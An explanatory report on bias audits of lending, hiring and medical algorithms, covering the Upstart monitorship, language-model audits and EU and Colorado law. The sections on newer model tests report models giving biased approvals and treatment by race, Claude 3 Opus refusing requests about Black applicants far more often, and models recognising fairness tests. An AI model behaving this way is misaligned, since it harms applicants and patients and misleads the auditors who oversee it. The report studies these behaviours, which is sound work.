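Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, add a significance test. The test assumes that the algorithm cannot be made fairer without making it less accurate. The analyst splits the data, uses one part to find a candidate replacement, and uses the other to check its accuracy for each of the two groups and the gap between them. All three checks must pass, so the overall p-value (the chance of a result at least this favourable if the assumption were true) is the largest of the p-values from the three checks.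 Because one split may be lucky, the analyst repeats the process and takes the median p-value, which must be below half the usual cut-off, or 2.5% for a 5% test.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. They found that a linear model could be much fairer without being less accurate, but they could not establish that accuracy could improve much without reducing fairness. If the linear model had failed the test, that would not have cleared the hospital, because the analyst might have picked a poor candidate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a test for lenders and others that have no outcome data for the people they refused.

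### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a real search for less discriminatory alternatives concerns Upstart, an American lending platform that uses machine learning and data on applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. In December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm was to test the model and look for alternatives that would "maintain the model's predictiveness".

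Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average income as other colleges. This adjustment depends on the college's racial make-up, but not on the applicant's race.

The monitor found no evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race, sex or age, and no price gaps above its threshold. But it found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of White applicants', low enough to trigger a search for less discriminatory alternatives. The public reports leave out the exact figures as commercially sensitive. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says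 its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes the search. The team tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and tuned the model's settings. It measured performance by Upstart's own error score, which covers both defaults and early repayment. Most candidates were too inaccurate or did not narrow the gap. Two stood out:

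| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Both models raised approval rates for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted default alone as well as Upstart's model did. But Upstart updated its model before the work was finished, so the monitor recommended a method for future updates instead.

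The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative model performs well enough. The monitor estimated a standard error of 10 points from how much the current model's error score varied between random portions of the data. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative scoring within 10 points of it would serve the business equally well. Upstart instead compared the two models on the same portions of data and tested whether one was reliably worse.

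Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference. Suppose the current model's error scores on five portions are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative scores 5 points worse on each. The alternative's average is within the current model's margin of error, but comparing the two portion by portion shows that the alternative is worse every time. The same loans are hard to predict with either model, so most of the variation that the monitor measured affects both.

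The monitor reasonably replied that a reliable difference may still be too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on data from the development period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and did better on two of the five portions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the team had used later data, including the 2019 loans, to choose the alternative's inputs.

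A margin of error is an odd measure of business impact because it shrinks as the lender tests on more data, while the effect on profit stays the same. With Upstart's usual 15 portions of data instead of five, the margin would have been about 5 points. The projected 3.6% fall in investors' profit is a more direct measure, and it is not obviously trivial. However, the monitor distrusted that figure because it was calculated as if Upstart's own predictions were correct, and those predictions seemed to overestimate defaults.

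Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that neither side persuaded the other. The monitor conceded that a court might require an alternative model to perform as well as the current one, but warned that lenders would rarely if ever adopt an alternative under such a strict rule. The current model has usually been tuned to maximize its score on the chosen measure, so almost any change appears to reduce performance, and elaborate testing becomes "window-dressing".

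Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternatives when a group's ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed its own adversarial debiasing method, but planned to use it to reduce disparities only when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs. The monitor did not check Upstart's claims about the method but recommended that, if it works, Upstart use it whenever a ratio falls below 0.90.

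Black and colleagues take the monitorship as evidence that searches for less discriminatory alternatives work and that outsiders should not have to run them. The monitor looked at only two points in the development process and found an alternative it considered viable. But even with the company's cooperation, the work took nearly two years, and by then the model had changed.

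## How an audit is carried out and what it can show

Upstart provided its monitor with data, staff time and a model that could be retrained. Most auditors get much less, which limits what they can conclude. A full disparate-impact audit also needs the lender, the model's developer and the auditor, because each knows things that the others do not.

### The audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor examines the invented lender, which approved 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B. She starts by defining the decision and the population. If another 200 people in group B gave up when an online identity check failed, counting them as applicants would lower group B's approval rate from 50% to 42%. She then has a written scope that specifies the decision, period, model version and groups. The lender or a regulator usually sets the scope, but a hired auditor should be free to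 object to it, because a narrow scope can leave out the problem.

Next she lists every rule and model stage between an application and a decision. In this case they are the two-year address rule, the score, the threshold and the underwriters who can overrule it. The resulting map shows how many people in each group drop out at each stage. A developer who sold the lender its model can explain the score, but only the lender knows about the address rule and its underwriters' habits.

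The lender then supplies its decisions, later repayment records and each applicant's recorded or estimated group. The auditor checks that the totals match the lender's other records and notes who is missing from the data. Anyone competent in statistics can use this data to measure the gaps between groups at each stage and in the final decisions, so measurement is the easiest step for a law to require.

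To find what drives a gap, the auditor reruns past applications without the address rule, and the gap falls from 30 percentage points to 18. She can test a model input by dropping it, retraining the model and measuring the gap again. She should test overlapping inputs together, because if she drops only one, the retrained model can use the other to recover part of what it revealed. For example, dropping income alone might narrow the gap by 2 points and dropping debt alone by 3, while dropping both narrows it by 9. This step produces a list of causes with rough sizes, but it requires a working copy of the model, which usually only the developer can provide.

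The lender must then justify each rule that contributes to the gap, for instance with default rates for people who moved recently. An auditor can check that evidence, but a regulator or court decides whether it satisfies the law. The developer is best placed to search for less discriminatory alternatives, and an auditor can check or repeat the search. The search produces a set of candidate models, with the performance and disparity of each.

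The auditor should report every measure she calculated, including the unfavourable ones, and state what she could not examine. The report's recipient also matters, because a company that commissions an audit through its lawyers may be able to keep the results confidential.

After release, the lender should repeat the measurements on a schedule and whenever the model, the threshold or the instructions to staff change. It should decide in advance how large a gap will trigger a new investigation. Outsiders seldom do this kind of monitoring. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that third-party audits have changed vendors' behaviour, but that researchers almost always build them by hand and run them once.

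### Three levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit invented applications and compare the answers | How real applicants fared |
| Decision records | Measure gaps, and error rates where outcomes are known | Which inputs cause a gap, and whether a better model exists |
| Working model and training data | Change inputs, retrain the model and search for alternatives | What staff do with the scores |

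An outside auditor can usually see only a system's outputs, while a regulator can often demand access to everything else. A developer has the model but may never learn which applicants its customers approved. Reading the source code alone adds little, because a model's behaviour depends on what it learned from data.

### Paired-input tests

An auditor who can see only a model's outputs can still run a paired-input test, submitting two applications that differ only in a name or a stated trait and comparing the answers. Economists have long tested human employers this way, by sending out fictitious résumés under different names. The test is cleaner with a model, which can assess the same case twice with no memory of the first time. If the answers differ by more than random variation, the change in the application caused the difference. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating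 Disorders* points out that the test cannot show why the model responded to the change.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, applied the method to mortgages. They took 1,000 real American applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or White and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, and its suggested rates were 0.35 percentage points higher. Labelling an applicant Black reduced approvals about as much as lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points. The approval gap was wider for weaker applicants, reaching 13.3 percentage points at a credit score of about 654.

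All eight models in the study, the leading ones of early 2024, suggested higher rates for Black applicants. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, answered almost every request about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. A tester who discarded unanswered requests would miss that difference.

Lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tried indirect signals. Distinctively Black names lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approvals by 1.3 percentage points and raised its interest rates by 0.10 points. Placing the applicant in the city with the largest Black share of residents in the state raised interest rates by 0.06 points and had no significant effect on approvals. Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap for applicants labelled Black and cut the interest rate gap by about 60%.

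In 2025, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, with Mahmud Omar as first author, published a much larger test of clinical recommendations in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The team compared these with doctors' judgements and with each model's answer to the same case without a background label.

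Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that language models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental health assessment more often when cases were labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income. More care is not always better, so a tester has to decide whether more or less care counts as harm before reading the results. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

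### Tests of newer models

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports the first repeat of the audit, in which GPT-5 was given 500 emergency cases with the same kinds of labels. GPT-5's decisions varied by label at least as much as GPT-4o's had. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

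Two tests from autumn 2026 found much less evidence of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction for multiple tests. To check that their method could find bias, they added artificial disparities to the triage data, and it reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Their evidence against bias is strong for pain ratings but weaker for opioids, where their first experiment could not rule out differences of about 20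 percentage points.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They presented each application twice, once with its true neighbourhood data and once with data from a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models denied applications significantly more often with the true data, by as much as 20.6 percentage points. The fourth, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in decisions, but when it denied both versions, it tended to give more reasons for the one with the true data. Applicants use those reasons to decide what to fix before applying again. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gaps, unlike the "use no bias" prompt in the 2024 experiment.

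These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differed. Agarwal and colleagues told the models the percentage of minority residents, while Vohra and Ravikiran gave only names. Real lenders had also denied every application in the neighbourhood test, and the earlier mortgage study found its largest gaps among weak applicants. Model size alone does not explain the difference, because Young and Matthews tested small open models too. A good result for one model, prompt and signal is therefore weak evidence about another combination. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that a test using a single signal of race disagreed with the majority of signals in 32.4% of comparisons. Dialect disagreed with the majority most often, and a name-swap test does not cover it.

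Random variation can also look like bias, because a language model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a clinical system that did so in 8.7% of repeated runs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding a demographic label changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be random, so a tester should first measure how often answers change when the prompt is identical, and then check whether the remaining changes mostly favour one group.

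Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names. The models ranked all four candidates equally and, when later asked what the request had been for, described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The equal ranking may not have been a reaction to being tested, since the models also ranked candidates equally when they differed only in a hobby. When the comparison was hidden among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a test only 2% of the time, so testers should disguise their comparisons where they can.

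### Why a paired test can miss disparate impact

The invented lender's model never receives an applicant's group. If a tester changed the name on all 2,000 applications, every answer would stay the same, and she would report no difference despite the 30-point gap in approvals.

The test misses this gap because it holds constant the income, debts and address history through which the gap arises. Both versions of an application show the same time at the same address, so the two-year rule treats them identically. But the rule turns away five times as many otherwise acceptable applicants in group B as in group A. A name-swap test would also find nothing in the race-blind mortgage software that Bhutta and colleagues studied, although the software recommended minority applicants less often.

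Conversely, if Black applicants are stronger on average, a model might mark them down and still produce equal approval rates across groups. An auditor who compared only overall rates would miss this, but a paired test could catch it. An auditor therefore needs a paired test to look for differential treatment and real decisions to look for disparate impact.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, is the best-studied attempt to make bias audits compulsory. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Auditors mainly calculate selection rates and adverse impact ratios by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers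 to justify their tools or look for better ones.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. When a report is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool or decided that the law did not apply.

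The city has not filled this gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with how it handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

An employer that complies fully may still publish a misleading number. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games, and models built by one vendor, pymetrics, used the results to determine whether to recommend them. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

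The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They found it against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. Pooling the positions can hide such gaps because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If a tool recommends 60% of White and 40% of Black applicants for finance jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs, both groups have an overall rate of 50% when each group applies equally to the two kinds of job.

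American guidelines assess hiring one job at a time, but New York's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine that data. An employer may therefore rely on a ratio that does not describe any of its own jobs. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the hiring firm is legally exposed, not the vendor. Vendors may be exposed too, as a federal judge has ruled that the vendor Workday can be treated as an employer under anti-discrimination law.

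The study does not show that the tools were unlawful. Bommasani and colleagues had no evidence on how well the games predicted job performance, and could not tell whether pymetrics could have built less discriminatory models at a similar cost. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups studied, so the count of affected positions is probably too low.

### Choosing a favourable result

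In the hiring data, the result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. The pooled figures show no adverse impact, but testing each position separately finds it against Black applicants in 17.6% of positions, or 10.6% after correction for multiple tests. More than one of these choices is defensible, so a dishonest analyst could pick whichever gives the most convenient result.

Black, Gillis and Hall named this problem "d-hacking" in 2024, after "p-hacking", which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. A company d-hacks, deliberately or not, when it selects a model or a test because the fairness figures look good on one sample. Suppose a lender's true approval rates for two groups are 80% and 60%, a ratio of 0.75, and it receives 100 applications from each group every month. By chance, the ratio would reach 0.8 in about one month in four, so over a year the lender would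 almost certainly have at least one passing month to show an auditor.

Careful researchers can make a similar mistake. In one part of their experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran saw an apparent penalty of 0.32 points against Black applicants, but the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01 points.

The best protection is to set the period, groups, measures and threshold in writing before anyone sees the results, and to report every analysis. An auditor should also draw her own sample from the full records instead of accepting one the company prepared.

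### Who controls the auditor

A company that pays for an audit can influence it without falsifying anything, by limiting what the auditor examines. Pymetrics had earlier funded outside researchers, who inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. The Stanford-led team examined results for real applicants across all positions and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Both findings can be true, because a model that avoids adverse impact on its training data may still produce it among the people who later apply.

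Payment matters less than control over scope and publication. The agreement that gave Bommasani and colleagues their data barred pymetrics from editing, restricting or vetoing the research, but required them to keep proprietary information confidential. A hired auditor could ask for similar terms and a fee that does not depend on the result. Few companies have a reason to agree, so unless the law requires access, the most independent auditors will usually have the least. The researchers acknowledge that their own findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

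### From the score to the decision

Even an independent audit of a model does not cover what people do with its output. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes a hiring tool's technical behaviour from the outcomes of the process around it. The hiring study could observe only the tool. With about 2,400 applications per position, managers probably rejected most applicants the models did not recommend, but the researchers did not know how managers used the recommendations in their final decisions. In earlier research that the study cites, some employers found better candidates by following an algorithm's advice, but in another case people advised by an algorithm made more discriminatory choices than people deciding alone.

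Suppose the invented lender adopts a model that recommends approving 800 people in group A and 660 in group B, a ratio of 0.825. Its underwriters then approve 40 people in group A whom the model rejected, and reject 40 in group B whom it recommended. The final approval rates are 84% and 62%, so the ratio falls to 0.74. To detect this, an auditor needs the model's recommendation, the final decision and the reason for each override, and many organisations do not keep all three.

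## Testing duties that apply across sectors

In 2024 the European Union and Colorado each passed a law to guard against bias in AI systems that make or influence important decisions in any industry. Neither law's main duties have taken effect. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, and Colorado replaced its act before it came into force.

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

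The EU AI Act makes a system high-risk in two ways. The first is a list of uses, known as Annex III. It includes systems for:

- judging a person's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance
- deciding, for a public authority, who can get essential benefits and services, including healthcare
- admitting students, grading them, choosing their level of education or watching them for cheating in tests.

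An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess before sale. Software that helps doctors diagnose a disease usually qualifies, because it is a medical device.

A company can declare that a system on the AI Act's high-risk list is not high-risk if the system does not materially influence decisions. The company has to document its reasons and register the system. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows. Profiling means using personal data to automatically evaluate things about a person, such as her finances or health, so a lender cannot use this exemption for a credit score.

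### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. The hypothetical lender would be both if it built its own model.

Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will assess. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. Under this rule, the developer of the hospital algorithm that predicted cost would have had to state that it was treating cost as a sign of illness, which might have exposed the mistake.

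Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. For systems that keep learning after release, the provider must also reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs. Suppose the invented lender's model updates itself every month using only the loans it approved. It refuses half of group B, so it learns less about that group and may go on refusing good borrowers. Article 10 also requires providers of other models to look for such loops in their data.

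Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a listed system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders, and life and health insurers. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The assessment does not involve testing the system's real decisions.

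These duties leave a gap for deployers, such as a bank that buys a credit model. Only the bank knows whom it approved, but neither Article 10 nor Article 27 requires it to compare approval rates between groups. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so whether it has to make that comparison depends largely on those instructions.

### No number for fairness

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act does not set a numerical fairness threshold or prescribe a fairness criterion, and it leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

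The European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The European Commission requested it to support the AI Act's rules on data (CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*). The standards bodies circulated a working draft in March 2026 and opened a later one for public comment in October. DIN, the German standards institute, lists its edition of the draft for November (*Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

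According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, the October draft would require a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the provider would choose a metric, justify the choice and set its tolerance before testing. It would record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The provider would have to show that the system is acceptable rather than presume it.

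Fixing the tolerance first is a good defence against d-hacking, but it does not stop a provider from choosing a convenient metric. If the invented lender chose predictive parity and allowed a gap of two percentage points, it would pass easily, because 90% of approved applicants repay in both groups. If it chose equal opportunity with the same tolerance, it would fail, because its true positive rates are 90% and 75%. Since the provider has a duty to justify its metric, a regulator can at least reject the justification.

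The draft also requires tests of data and outputs but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The required tests would therefore miss a gap that underwriters create by overruling the model.

Napolitano's main complaint is about secrecy. Providers will share the bias profile with the authorities, but applicants have no right to know which fairness criterion a provider chose or how large a gap it accepts. Most providers of systems on the Annex III list will also assess their own compliance, with no outside audit before release. Discovery will then depend on someone taking the trouble to look, as the campaign group Global Witness did with Facebook's job advertisements. It found that in France, 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers were women, and France's equalities regulator later ruled that the system discriminated. (Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the ruling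 and said that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an advertisement.)

Equality bodies will have somewhat more power than applicants, because the Act gives authorities that protect fundamental rights a way to obtain a system's documentation. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) is a guide for these bodies, though it predates the 2026 amendments.

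Publishing the bias profile would do more good than setting a single numerical threshold, because it would let outsiders challenge both the metric and the tolerance. A threshold would make providers easier to compare, but lenders could game it just as they can game the four-fifths rule.

There is also a dispute over whether standards bodies should make these choices at all. Industry experts do much of the work in such bodies, and *Standardised bias?* questions whether settling matters of fundamental rights this way is feasible or legitimate. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

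### The 2026 delay

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. Lawmakers said this was partly because delays to the standards and to national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties for uses on the Annex III list now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market when the duties start will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

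The amendments drew criticism from opposing sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". ENNHRI and Equinet, which represent Europe's human rights institutions and equality bodies, objected that the Commission had proposed the changes without adequate impact assessment or public consultation.

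The delay has a reasonable basis, because a provider can hardly be confident of meeting a duty before its technical details are settled. But it also means that Article 10 does not protect a person refused a loan in 2026. She has to rely on the older laws against direct and indirect discrimination, which the Act leaves in place and which apply whether or not the lender tested its model.

### Article 4a: sensitive data for bias testing

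European lenders, like American ones, have difficulty measuring racial gaps, but for a different reason. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Disability usually counts as health data. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender needs no special permission to test for gaps by sex or age.

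Estimating ethnicity from a surname probably does not avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly can also fall within the special categories.

The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data for detecting and correcting bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. All of them may use the data only where strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

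1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
3. Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
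6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, and the permission supports that duty. Article 4a expressly does not oblige anyone else to test. Lawmakers wanted the permission to apply before the high-risk duties do, so that providers could prepare.

The European Union's lawmakers gave two reasons for widening it. Bias can come from how a deployer uses a system, which the provider may never see, and it can arise in systems outside the high-risk rules, such as some tools that score applications for permits. Both reasons are sound. The lender whose underwriters overruled the model could not find the gap in its own decisions without group data, however carefully the provider had tested the model.

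The objection is that more organisations will hold records of people's ethnicity, health and religion, and could use "bias testing" as an excuse to collect them. The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal in January 2026. According to Mondaq, they supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply but said this must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. The National Law Review reports that they wanted sensitive data to still be used only where strictly necessary, within a clearly limited scope and with robust safeguards. The final text largely includes these conditions.

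Two of the safeguards may hinder good testing. An outside auditor could count as one of the "other parties" who may not see the data, and would then have to rely on totals the company calculated. A lender that deletes its group data after correcting a bias would have to collect the data again, and justify doing so, to check the next year whether the gap had returned.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have gone further than the EU in one respect, by requiring deployers as well as developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Most deployers would also have had to assess each high-risk system's impact every year.

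The act never took effect. Colorado had postponed it to 30 June 2026 when the company x.AI challenged it in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in lending, insurance, healthcare, education, housing, employment and essential public services. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the tool's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the result and access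 to the main evidence, and may not simply defer to the tool.

| | Colorado's 2024 act | SB 26-189 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to guard against bias | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None | Providers examine their data and mitigate bias |
| Impact assessment | Every year, for most deployers | None | Before first use, for some deployers |
| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |

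The new law also has large exceptions. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most of the law does not apply to medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees. Hospitals and other organisations under the federal health privacy law are also exempt from most of it, except in hiring and decisions about financial help for patients. Schools can mostly use their existing procedures for student records. Lenders get less relief, because they can use the refusal notices that federal law already requires only if those notices also contain what Colorado requires.

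Industry groups had argued that the 2024 act would be expensive and drive technology companies out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. "Reasonable care" is also a vague standard for a company that does not know which fairness criterion a court would apply. Supporters of the replacement can add that explanations and reviews help individuals with specific mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else.

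Those rights do much less to address disparate impact. Under SB 26-189, the invented lender would give an accurate explanation to everyone it turned away under its two-year address rule, and a reviewer could confirm that it had applied the rule correctly. None of those applicants would learn that the rule fell mainly on group B. Only a comparison of the groups would show that, and the new law doesn't require one.

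SB 26-189 preserves liability for discrimination. A person can still sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act or federal law where those laws allow it, and complying with SB 26-189 is no defence. A court must apportion fault between the developer and the deployer. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other, so Holland & Knight (2026) recommends reviewing contracts with AI vendors immediately. This liability gives both companies a reason to test, but a weaker one where the courts or the federal government reject disparate-impact claims, as the CFPB now does for credit.

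Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible. The Colorado General Assembly told the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

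In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

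That criticism is partly right about a law that requires equal outcomes for groups with different base rates. But the 2024 act required only reasonable care, which a lender can often take without distorting anything, for instance by adopting a less discriminatory alternative that is equally accurate.

Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so an executive order cannot repeal one, but a state may back down if it is threatened with a lawsuit or the loss of federal money. Lowenstein Sandler lists the order and the federal lawsuit among the pressures on Colorado, whose attorney general, Phil Weiser, had promised not to enforce the 2024 act while the replacement was pending. The replacement could also be challenged. x.AI's case was still open when Polis signed it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could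 delay the January start.

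## Lending and insurance

From January 2027, Colorado's new AI law will require lenders to explain refusals but not to compare outcomes across groups. Rules written specifically for lenders and insurers come closer to requiring that comparison. Most of the lending rules only give lenders an incentive to test, because a lender that has measured its disparities and looked for alternatives can better defend itself if sued. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York tell insurers to test.

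| Rule | Whom it covers | What it means for disparate-impact testing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All lenders | Little reason to test, if courts accept the CFPB's 2026 reading |
| Fair Housing Act | Home lenders | Tests can support a defence |
| New Jersey's 2025 rules | Lenders in the state | Tests can support a defence |
| California's 2026 act | State-supervised mortgage lenders | State examiners check lenders, usually every four years |
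| Colorado's insurance rules | Life, car and health insurers | Insurers must document tests for unfair discrimination |
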